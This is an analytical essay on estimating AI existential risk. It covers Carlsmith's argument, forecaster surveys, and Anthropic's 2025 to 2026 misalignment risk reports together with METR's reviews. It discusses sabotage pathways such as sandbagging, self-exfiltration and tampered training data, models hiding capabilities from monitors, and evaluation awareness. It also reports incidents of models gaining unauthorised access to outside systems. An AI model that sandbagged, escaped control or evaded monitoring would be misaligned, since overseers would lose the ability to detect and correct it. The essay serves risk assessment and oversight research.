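Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any conditions. He still gives premise 3 only 40%, because a deployed system has to behave well only in the situations it meets, and he thinks ordinary testing would expose many faults unless the system hides them. On premise 5, he points out that $1 trillion is roughly the damage from six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of humans losing control.

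Carlsmith considers all these numbers tentative. He got about 1% with low guesses for every premise and about 40% with high guesses. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the premises, so the conversion below uses those from 2021.

### From all systems to one

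Premise 4 is about "some" deployed systems, and premise 5 is about the combined effect of their power-seeking. Carlsmith's 5% is therefore the cumulative risk from all APS systems deployed before 2070.

The first two premises are about whether such systems will exist. A developer with one ready for release already knows that they will, so only the last four matter:

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 9.9%

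The next step needs a number of systems, which Carlsmith doesn't estimate. Suppose there are 100, all equally dangerous. The independence formula from the first section, run backwards, gives the risk for each one. The answer depends on how far the systems fail together:

| Assumption about the 100 systems | Risk that each one carries |
|---|---|
| All are independent | 0.10% |
| Ten developers make ten each, and each developer's systems fail together | 1.0% |
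| All share one fate | 9.9% |

So two people could accept every one of Carlsmith's numbers and still differ a hundredfold about a single system.

Carlsmith's argument includes one shared cause, because the difficulty of alignment in premise 3 is the same for every system. Suppose that the whole risk falls in the 40% of cases where alignment is hard, and that the systems otherwise fail independently. The total risk in those cases is then 24.7%, or 0.28% for each of 100 systems. Averaged over all cases, the risk per system is 0.11%, barely above the top row. For the risk per system to be near 9.9%, the systems would have to fail together even within the hard cases. Carlsmith suggests this could happen if a misaligned system behaved well for years, until other misaligned systems had disrupted civilisation enough to make rebellion worth the risk.

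In the bottom row, either all 100 systems fail or none do. Cancelling one hardly reduces the total risk, because the other 99 could still fail.

Dividing the risk equally among systems is also unrealistic, because early systems are probably weaker than later ones and so should get a smaller share. And if many systems each took only a little power, part of Carlsmith's figure would be contributory risk rather than direct risk.

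### What a developer could measure

A developer can do better than divide a worldwide guess by 100. After checking that its system really has the APS properties, it can put narrower questions in place of the remaining premises:

1. Would this system seek power in unintended ways in any situation it will actually meet?
2. If so, would it do serious harm before somebody corrected it?
3. If it did, could it go on to disempower nearly everyone for good?
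4. Would that be an existential catastrophe?

Carlsmith says the answer to the first question depends on the system's capabilities, objectives and circumstances. A developer can measure many capabilities and chooses many of the circumstances, such as which computers the system can reach and who monitors it. Objectives are the hardest to observe. The main worry is a system that pretends to be safe, which Carlsmith considers a fairly specific behaviour. To do this, the system would have to care about being deployed, stand to gain from deployment, and avoid detection. A developer could look for evidence on each condition.

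For the second and third questions, Carlsmith lists things that could help a system gain power: breaking into computers, buying or stealing computing capacity, working unnoticed, paying or persuading people, and coordinating with its own copies. A developer can test for several of these abilities and restrict access to some of the resources. The developer has much less evidence about how well banks, governments and power companies would defend themselves, and almost none on the fourth question, which is mostly about values.

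With invented answers of 5%, 10%, 1% and 95%, the risk is about 1 in 21,000. If the first three are each ten times too low, it is almost 5%. Such an error is quite possible, because one mistake could affect all three. A system that deceived its testers about its objectives might also have hidden some of its abilities. A long record of safe use is weak evidence against that kind of system, since it would have behaved well while it waited. (Anthropic's assessments of its own models come in the next section.)

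### Do extra steps lower the answer?

Splitting an argument into many steps can make the final estimate too low, a problem that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy" and Carlsmith discusses at some length. People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the total. If someone assigns 90% to each of ten steps that are really close to certain, the total is only 35%. People may also fail to imagine properly that the earlier steps have come true when they estimate the later ones, and catastrophe could arrive by a route that skips a step.

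Carlsmith accepts the point about other routes, calls his estimate a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises. He replies to the rest of the criticism that a shorter argument can hide steps that still have to happen, and that some events do need many conditions. He also tried a version with three premises, assigning them 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak support for the original estimate, as he more or less admits, because he was already used to the six-premise numbers.

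A survey in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's entry in a 2022 essay contest, provides a slightly better test. Forty-two people interested in AI risk estimated the probability of each step in a modified Carlsmith argument, assuming that somebody builds human-level AI, and also estimated the total probability directly. Their average answers for the steps multiply to 18.7%, while their direct estimates averaged 23.2%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. The stepwise estimates were therefore about a fifth to a quarter lower. The true effect may be larger, since people who answer both questions on one form can adjust their answers to match. But even a factor of two would be small compared with the disagreement among respondents.

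### Where Bates's 1.6% comes from

Bates's headline figure, 1.6%, is much lower than any of these. It comes from 5,000 simulations, each of which picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each step, and multiplied the answers together. About half the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world.

Suppose, in a smaller example, that a catastrophe needs two steps, each with a probability of 50%, so the risk is 25%. Now suppose the estimator thinks each probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other. The four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is only 9%, but their mean is still 25%, because the one-in-four chance of an 81% risk offsets the three-in-four chance of a risk below 10%.

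Researchers on the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project found the same thing when they rebuilt Carlsmith's argument as an interactive model in the program Analytica. As they widened the uncertainty around his six numbers, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the average hardly moved. They also noticed that the effect reverses if the argument is framed as several things that must all go right for humanity to survive. Extra uncertainty then lowers the median chance of survival and so raises the median risk. Since rephrasing an argument doesn't change the risk, they called the apparent fall an illusion.

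Bates's 1.6% has the same problem as a median. It is a geometric mean of odds, calculated by multiplying the odds from all 5,000 simulations and taking the 5,000th root, and very small values pull this kind of average down sharply. A commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation, the fund's parent body, wrote under the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, that the ordinary average of Bates's results was 9.65%. Even that looks oddly low, because with independent draws the ordinary average should be close to the survey's 18.7%.

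The commenter then described a bet that pays $80 on a win and costs $20 on a loss. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and the bettor considers both equally likely. The ordinary average is 25%, which makes the bet worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds implies a chance of about 9%, so a bettor who used it would refuse the bet and give up that expected gain. Bates replied that no single average can replace the full distribution, and admitted having no principled reason to prefer the geometric mean here. As the commenter agreed, the geometric mean can be a reasonable way to pool several experts' forecasts. But for a developer deciding whether to release a system, the ordinary average is the right one.

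Mixing different people's answers may also have lowered the result. Someone who thinks alignment is hard probably also thinks a misaligned system would be hard to stop. If the probabilities of the two uncertain steps in the example are always either both low or both high, the only possible products are 1% and 81%, and the average rises from 25% to 41%.

The Analytica model's final figure depends largely on how much weight the user gives each argument. The model includes estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers, whose median answers give a risk of about 9%, and lets users combine these with broader arguments. For example, past predictions of doom have usually been wrong, which lowers the estimate, and humans have displaced many less intelligent species, which raises it.

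Bates's most useful suggestion doesn't depend on the choice of average. If experts' answers are spread between very safe and very dangerous worlds, finding out which kind we live in is worth a lot of money and effort. Bates thought the most informative question was whether people could contain a misbehaving system. The self-described experts gave a 76% chance that people could not, compared with an average of 57% for all respondents.

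### What specialists and forecasters predict

Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting things like elections and wars, give estimates of AI risk roughly ten times lower than those of AI specialists. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the experts also disagreed widely among themselves, with a quarter giving 0.25% or less and another quarter giving 12% or more. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another and were offered money for succeeding, but few changed their minds.

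The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. According to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

The institute's latest figures come from a survey of its expert panel in May and June 2026, which appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). It asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median expert's answers were:

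| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI remains a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures include disasters from which humanity would recover and leave out a permanent loss of control in which few people die, so they are not probabilities of existential catastrophe. Because they cover all AI systems together, they also need the same conversion as Carlsmith's estimate.

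The survey also suggests that superforecasters aren't less worried than experts about AI in general. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. The earlier disagreement was about whether AI could kill everyone, and evidence about smaller accidents may do little to settle it.

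Which row of the table matters more depends on how fast AI improves, and it has probably improved faster than the panel expected. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026 (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). This early success is a reason to take the rapid row seriously, though one success can't refute a 60% forecast.

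### Hubinger's 10% and the language models' 10%

In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. In Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10% and says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

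He added that the risk from present models is low, so nearly all of his 10% comes from systems that nobody has built yet. His concern is superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. He did not explain how AI might kill everyone, as GDN Online noted, so nobody can break his estimate into steps and check them. Axios observed that researchers may use a figure like 10% to express enormous uncertainty, while the public hears it as a safety engineer's warning about a plane. Both groups could be using the number correctly, since a 10% risk is just as bad for someone deciding whether to board whether it reflects uncertainty or a known fault.

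AI models give a similar number. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. In an earlier survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question with a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

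The close agreement among the models is weak evidence about the risk. They were trained on overlapping text, including published surveys on this question, and 18% of their explanations referred to experts, forecasters or polls. Asking 241 models is more like asking a few people many times than polling 241 independent experts, and Kauk himself doubts that the answers are independent judgements.

More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk suggests that more capable models might have some information about their own abilities, though he stresses that his results don't show this. Letting models reason for longer barely changed their estimates. He also asked about future AI in general, not about the risk from the model answering.

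### Do the numbers mean anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all such probabilities. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways, none of which works for extinction by AI. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI, and we can learn little about losing control of a machine from the nearest comparisons, such as the industrial revolution. The second is to combine observations with theory, as astronomers do when they use physics to estimate the risk from asteroids, but there is no comparable theory for AI. The third is to point to the forecaster's track record, but they argue that no track record could show skill at predicting something so rare and so unlike anything people have forecast before.

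They support the last claim with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell from the usual scores that this forecaster is worse. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks for a whole career without anyone noticing.

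The figure of a hundred million depends partly on the set-up, in which 99% of the events are common enough for both forecasters to give identical answers. Suppose instead that somebody tests the cautious forecaster, who answers 1%, only on events with a true probability of one in a million. Over 500 such events, that forecaster would expect about five to occur, and almost certainly none would. If 1% were right, the chance of seeing none would be less than 1%, so a few hundred well-chosen questions would expose the error. The stronger part of the argument still holds, which is that skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to AI.

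Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change everything are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Under some scoring rules, a forecaster receives an infinite penalty for giving 0% to an event that then happens, which encourages high guesses. The two say there are also reasons the estimates could be too low, but they set these aside because they think anyone who wants to restrict AI must justify doing so.

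Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied to them. She discloses that she works at the forecasting site Metaculus. Her best evidence is about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which many commentators thought unlikely. Metaculus users gave it a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. The users did well at forecasting a fairly unusual event, but they had weeks of news about troop movements to go on and found out within months whether they were right, advantages that people forecasting extinction don't have.

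Hickman's other argument, that numbers force people to be clear, is more convincing. She imagines someone who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the American power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, this person would raise the risk to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the person's original estimate. Hickman doesn't mention the inconsistency, but it supports her argument, because nobody could have found it if the person had called the risk "negligible" and the attack "unlikely".

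A reader objected under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, which is also a forecast about an unprecedented event. Hickman asks how large the increase would be. They could appeal to the burden of proof, but that concerns who should have to justify a policy and doesn't make their forecast more reliable.

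They object only to using these numbers in public policy. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, so by their standard an AI developer may use them. They hold governments to a stricter standard because, they argue, a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. But a company that releases a system because it guesses the risk to be 1 in 10,000 also imposes its guess on everyone else, so it seems odd to ask less of the company than of the state.

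## Anthropic's risk reports on its own models, 2025 to 2026

A developer can use its own tests and logs to partly answer Carlsmith's narrower questions, such as whether a particular system would seek power and whether anyone would stop it in time. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made a first full attempt in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, and at the time they knew of no comparable document from another leading developer. Anthropic has repeated the exercise several times since. The ratings below are for misalignment, which roughly means a model acting on aims or reasoning that its developer would reject.

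| Date | Models | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

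None of these ratings comes with a probability. They also measure something different from the chance that the model causes an existential catastrophe.

### Eight pathways, mostly contributory

The threat that Anthropic assesses is sabotage by a model with extensive access inside an organisation. In February, Anthropic listed eight ways this could happen, which fall into pairs:

- The model could weaken safety research, either by holding back effort across many projects (known as sandbagging) or by undermining particular ones.
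- It could help future misaligned models, through hidden flaws in code or tampered training data.
- It could get out of the company's control, by copying itself to outside computers or by running inside the company without permission.
- It could do similar damage elsewhere, in another AI developer's research or a major government's decisions.

Most of these pose contributory risk, because the harm comes later and the model itself does not kill anyone. A model escaping is the clearest candidate for direct risk.

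Anthropic concentrates on sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least 50% in relative terms. According to a footnote in the February report, the expected harm of such sabotage is about half that of the existing catastrophe risk. For example, if a later catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening, sabotage that raised the risk by 50% would take it to 15%. The expected harm of the added five percentage points is half that of the original 10% risk, or a twentieth of the harm of a certain catastrophe.

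The size of that increase depends on the reader's p(doom). For someone who puts the chance of the later catastrophe at 0.1%, the same sabotage adds 0.05 percentage points, a hundredth as much.

The scope has also changed between reports. In February, Anthropic included "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of harm. In April, it excluded honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people, so the later ratings cover less than the February one. The narrower scope makes the analysis more manageable, but it leaves out the harm a careless model can do by corrupting safety research.

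### Attempts and successes

Bowman and colleagues called the pilot a risk report instead of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They described the risk they found in Claude Opus 4 without arguing that it fell below a preset level. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complicated sabotage undetected. They did not think these general points were enough, so they also examined each pathway separately. Anthropic's full pilot report (2025) mostly covers evidence up to 20 August, about ten weeks before publication.

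Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a more explicit structure, which the company-wide report of that month shares. Anthropic made four claims:

1. Earlier models and the training process gave little reason to expect dangerous goals.
2. A battery of tests and audits, the alignment assessment, found none.
3. The model could not have undermined that assessment.
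4. It had limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, or to complete long tasks unaided.

The fourth claim was bound to weaken as models improved, and within two months it had. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, describes Claude Mythos Preview as much more capable than any earlier model and as working with more autonomy. The argument in that document has two parts. For a model to do harm, it must attempt a harmful action and the attempt must succeed, so

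risk = P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt).

Evidence about the model's behaviour and training goes into the first factor, and evidence about monitoring and security into the second. Evidence about how well the model can hide things goes into both.

Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because the risk depends on how likely a model is to succeed at causing harm as well as how likely it is to try. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* recounts the company's comparison with a skilled mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes climbers to more dangerous places. As a hypothetical example, suppose an older model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to cause harm and a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding if it tries, which makes the risk 1 in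 100,000. A successor that is half as likely to try but ten times as likely to succeed has a risk of 1 in 20,000, five times as high.

To estimate the first factor, Anthropic considered how training could have gone wrong. Training might reward bad behaviour directly, or reward a mild version that then spreads to more serious situations. A model might keep bad patterns from the text it first learns from, or pick them up from data that looks harmless item by item. A misaligned model might also deliberately behave well during training. Anthropic screened its training tasks for the first two problems and fixed many, but admitted missing some. It had also tried to create misaligned models, and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment. Anthropic said these experiments had significantly limited value as evidence about Mythos Preview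 because they used a much weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which it judged tolerable for Mythos Preview but not for more capable models. In the first version of the update, Anthropic expressed confidence in an "achievable path" to keeping risks low. In a revised version, it claimed only a path to significant improvement on the failures it had already identified in Mythos Preview. That is a much smaller claim, because the failures it had not identified could be worse.

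### The August formula

In August, Anthropic replaced the two factors with a more detailed account. It defined risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computation that nobody prevents. It set aside harm through routes other than the eight pathways and harm from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately, arguing separately that both are low. The remaining risk comes from accidental misalignment that acts through the eight pathways.

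This remainder has three parts. Known misalignment is the kind that Anthropic has reason to think exists, such as a model getting round a restriction to finish its task. Unknown pervasive misalignment would show up across a broad range of situations. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only under conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For each, the expected harm is

likelihood that it exists × harm if it does × fraction of that harm nobody prevents,

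and the three results add up to the risk through the eight pathways. Anthropic supported the factors with numbered claims, which amount to the following ratings:

| Type of misalignment | Likelihood | Harm if it exists | Fraction not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No separate rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low for likelihood and harm combined | (combined) | Low |

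Anthropic gives a different reason for reassurance in each row. It has seen the known kind of misalignment many times but does not consider it capable of catastrophic harm. Pervasive misalignment could be very harmful, but the company thinks it would have noticed. For the context-dependent kind, it relies mostly on experience and on how many things a model would have to get right to do serious damage.

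In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the formula is true, but only as an accounting identity, useful if someone can measure the factors. Nobody has measured them, though the formula does show where each judgement goes. He also rejects the "somewhat low" in the second row because, if pervasive misalignment exists and Anthropic has missed it, the company is badly wrong about its own model and is unlikely to be stopping the harm. This seems right, and it is the same point Carlsmith makes about conditional probabilities. The third factor has to be estimated for a world in which the first has already turned out badly, where the monitoring deserves less trust.

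Mowshowitz is also unconvinced that ruling out eight pathways rules out the rest. A company that prepares for eight dangers it has thought of learns little about how it would cope with a ninth. A fairer test would use dangers it hadn't prepared for.

### How much rests on covert capabilities

Anthropic's first numbered claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that the company uses to detect and limit bad behaviour. Most of the ratings of factors in the formula depend on this claim, although the claim isn't itself a rating. Anthropic has seen no severe misalignment and infers that there probably is none, but that inference works only if the models can't hide misalignment.

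The next table uses invented numbers to show what could happen to the total if the claim were false. Harm is the amount added to the probability of a later catastrophe, so 0.1 means ten percentage points.

| Type of misalignment | Models can't hide it well | Models can hide it well |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001 | 1 × 0.0001 × 0.8 = 0.00008 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.00003 | 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0018 |
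| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00005 | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.0008 |
| Total | 0.00009, or 1 in 11,000 | 0.00268, or 1 in 370 |

The total rises about thirtyfold. If the claim has a 5% chance of being false, Ord's formula for flawed arguments gives an overall risk of 0.95 × 0.00009 + 0.05 × 0.00268, or about 1 in 4,600. More than half of that risk comes from the second term, so extra precision in the left-hand column would hardly help.

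Anthropic's case for the claim rests mainly on tests of whether models can reason without showing it, keep secrets, and choose carefully when to act, all of which they do poorly. But a model with these abilities might conceal them during the tests. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that covert capabilities may be stronger than expected, and by Mowshowitz's account it accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but will become less so. That seems fair, because a model would have to be good at hiding things before it could hide that ability, and nobody has reported a model that was clumsy at hiding things and still went unnoticed for long.

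Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would probably have to try more than once to do lasting damage. Many of those attempts would happen where the company is watching, so it would probably catch at least one, which would be enough to prompt a fix. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of being caught, the company would have a 97% chance of catching at least one out of ten.

This result depends on assuming independence, as the cumulative risk formula did. If there is a 10% chance that a whole area of activity has no working monitor, the chance of catching anything there can't exceed 90%, however many attempts the model makes. Anthropic discovered such a gap in its own monitoring in the summer of 2026.

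### From "very low" to "low"

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Someone had misconfigured the tests, so models that had been told they were in a simulation without internet access were online. The company found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 test records. Mowshowitz, criticising the August report, objects that Anthropic noticed none of this until OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic to check its own past tests. He asks whether the company would notice the kind of misbehaviour that its argument requires it to notice.

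Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the first scan had missed. Staff found it in August while gathering records for an outside reviewer. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review, and found nothing else as serious.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the cybersecurity incidents when it raised its risk rating to "low". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's formal reasoning was that the numbered claims still supported "very low" but greater uncertainty called for caution. The Hugging Face break-in had made Anthropic less confident that serious misalignment would be obvious enough to notice. Anthropic had also not yet reviewed the records of another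 incident, which the UK AI Security Institute had reported from its own tests of Mythos 5.

The incidents are stronger evidence about Anthropic's detection than about its models' goals. Claude had been told that its targets were simulated, and all four cases came from tests built by the same partner. According to a list of criticisms in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic first told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", then later walked the letter back. The higher rating makes sense even under the company's original explanation, because the rating depends on people noticing such incidents. Misconfiguration explains why the models could reach real systems, but not why nobody noticed for months.

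Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic could not have rated the total risk "very low" in the August report anyway. It rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total can't be lower than one of its parts.

The rating also covers Model 2, a slightly more capable system that Anthropic uses only internally. On a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Keeping a model in-house removes the risk from outside customers, but most of the eight pathways involve the developer's own work. Keeping it in-house also means that outside users can't find and report problems.

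### Mythos 5.2 and the problem of suspicious models

In November, Anthropic again rated the risk "low", this time for Claude Mythos 5.2. The headings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that Anthropic presented this assessment as a set of changes from the August one, so it relies on the same argument and shares its dependence on covert capabilities.

Good behaviour in tests is also harder to interpret for this model because it often suspects that it is being tested. In 43% of the records from Anthropic's automated audits, readings of the model's internal states suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the 43% figure and criticises Anthropic for reporting how often this happens while giving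 almost no estimate of how much it changes the behaviour, or in which direction.

If auditors find misbehaviour in 1% of all records, and all of it is in the 57% where suspicion played no part, the rate among those records is about 1.75%, less than double. An increase that small would be little cause for concern on its own, but this rough correction assumes that a model which fails to spot a test behaves as it would in a real situation with a lot at stake, and those situations are hard to imitate convincingly. Anthropic could learn more by varying how realistic the same test is and measuring how the misbehaviour changes.

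### What "very low" could mean in numbers

Anthropic's risk ratings can be ranked, but the differences between them have no fixed size. In February the company rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible" and the risk from automated research "very low", so it presumably considered the second smaller. It rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty, and then described all its priority risks together as "low". In June, Anthropic corrected the rating in the summary of the Mythos 5 system card, the document it published with the model, from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. The August report rated Mythos 5 and Model 2 "low".

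Official definitions of similar phrases differ. "Very unlikely" means 0 to 10% in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 5 to 20% in American intelligence assessments. Such phrases can cover a wide range of probabilities, though few people would call a 5% chance of serious sabotage "very low".

Suppose that the rating refers to the chance of sabotage serious enough to raise the probability of a later catastrophe from 10% to 15%, and that this catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. Three readings of "very low" then give:

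| Chance of serious sabotage | Probability of catastrophe added by the model | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 4 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 20 million | 400 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 10,000, and a reasonable person could call either "very low". Including the hundredfold disagreement about the later catastrophe widens the range to a factor of a million. A change from "very low" to "low" could be a doubling or a hundredfold increase.

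Anthropic has no frequency data and no settled theory, so if it gave a figure like 1 in 10,000, readers might think somebody had calculated it, as happened with Compton's three in a million. Using words avoids this problem, but publishing a range and explaining that it is a judgement can also help prevent it. Carlsmith did so, and readers could then see which of his premises they disagreed with. A reader who suspects that Anthropic's "low" is ten times too optimistic has no number to adjust.

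### METR's reviews

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews companies' safety claims. It has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the pilot. Each time it has agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the overall level of risk, but it has often criticised the argument for that assessment.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts of the pilot report. Anthropic's own stress-testing team wrote a second review. One of its two authors was Evan Hubinger, who a year later put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. This is consistent with his view that the risk from present models is low, but "low" may include a wide range of probabilities for someone whose comparison is 10%. Both reviews endorsed the pilot's conclusion and questioned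 some of its evidence.

In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment assessment, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

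That last consideration isn't available to a developer deciding whether to release a model, and it is weaker than it looked at the time. Anthropic didn't find the January incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6, until August. The incident happened in a test, so METR was right about public use, but an absence of known incidents is reassuring only if someone would have found any that occurred.

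METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed the February report's section on automated research, which covers the danger that AI systems speed up AI development faster than people can manage. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that this risk was "very low" but considered the report's evidence inadequate, and it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. An outside reader who had only the report therefore had good reason to reject a conclusion that METR believed was true.

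The reviewers' access and independence have varied. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August analysis in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Mowshowitz sums up the result as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. Under terms like these, readers can be reassured about the review they see, but they can't tell whether a harsher one would have been published.

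METR had much more access for its work on automated research that autumn. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the reviewers could share their main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up its competitors.

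METR also tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary before METR approved it. METR (2026) found the model substantially better than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, at tasks with checkable answers. Because these results measure what the model can do, they help in estimating whether a sabotage attempt would succeed but provide almost no evidence about whether the model would attempt sabotage.

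### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly report on capabilities. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and it ties safeguards to those levels. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has similar thresholds, called critical capability levels. Neither company's levels are probabilities of catastrophe. A capability threshold is easier to test than a verdict of "low risk", because testers can give a model the relevant tasks and see whether it completes them. But a model that crosses a threshold can still be safe, and staying below one doesn't rule out damage of a kind the framework doesn't cover.

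METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the closest thing to a common assessment, and it comes from outside the companies. It covers misalignment risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks. It concentrates on rogue deployments, in which agents run without their developer's knowledge or permission, so it addresses only part of what Anthropic's eight pathways cover. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) summarised one reassuring finding, that it would be very hard for current models to disable or fool the systems monitoring them. That finding is close to Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities, and it too describes the models of early 2026.

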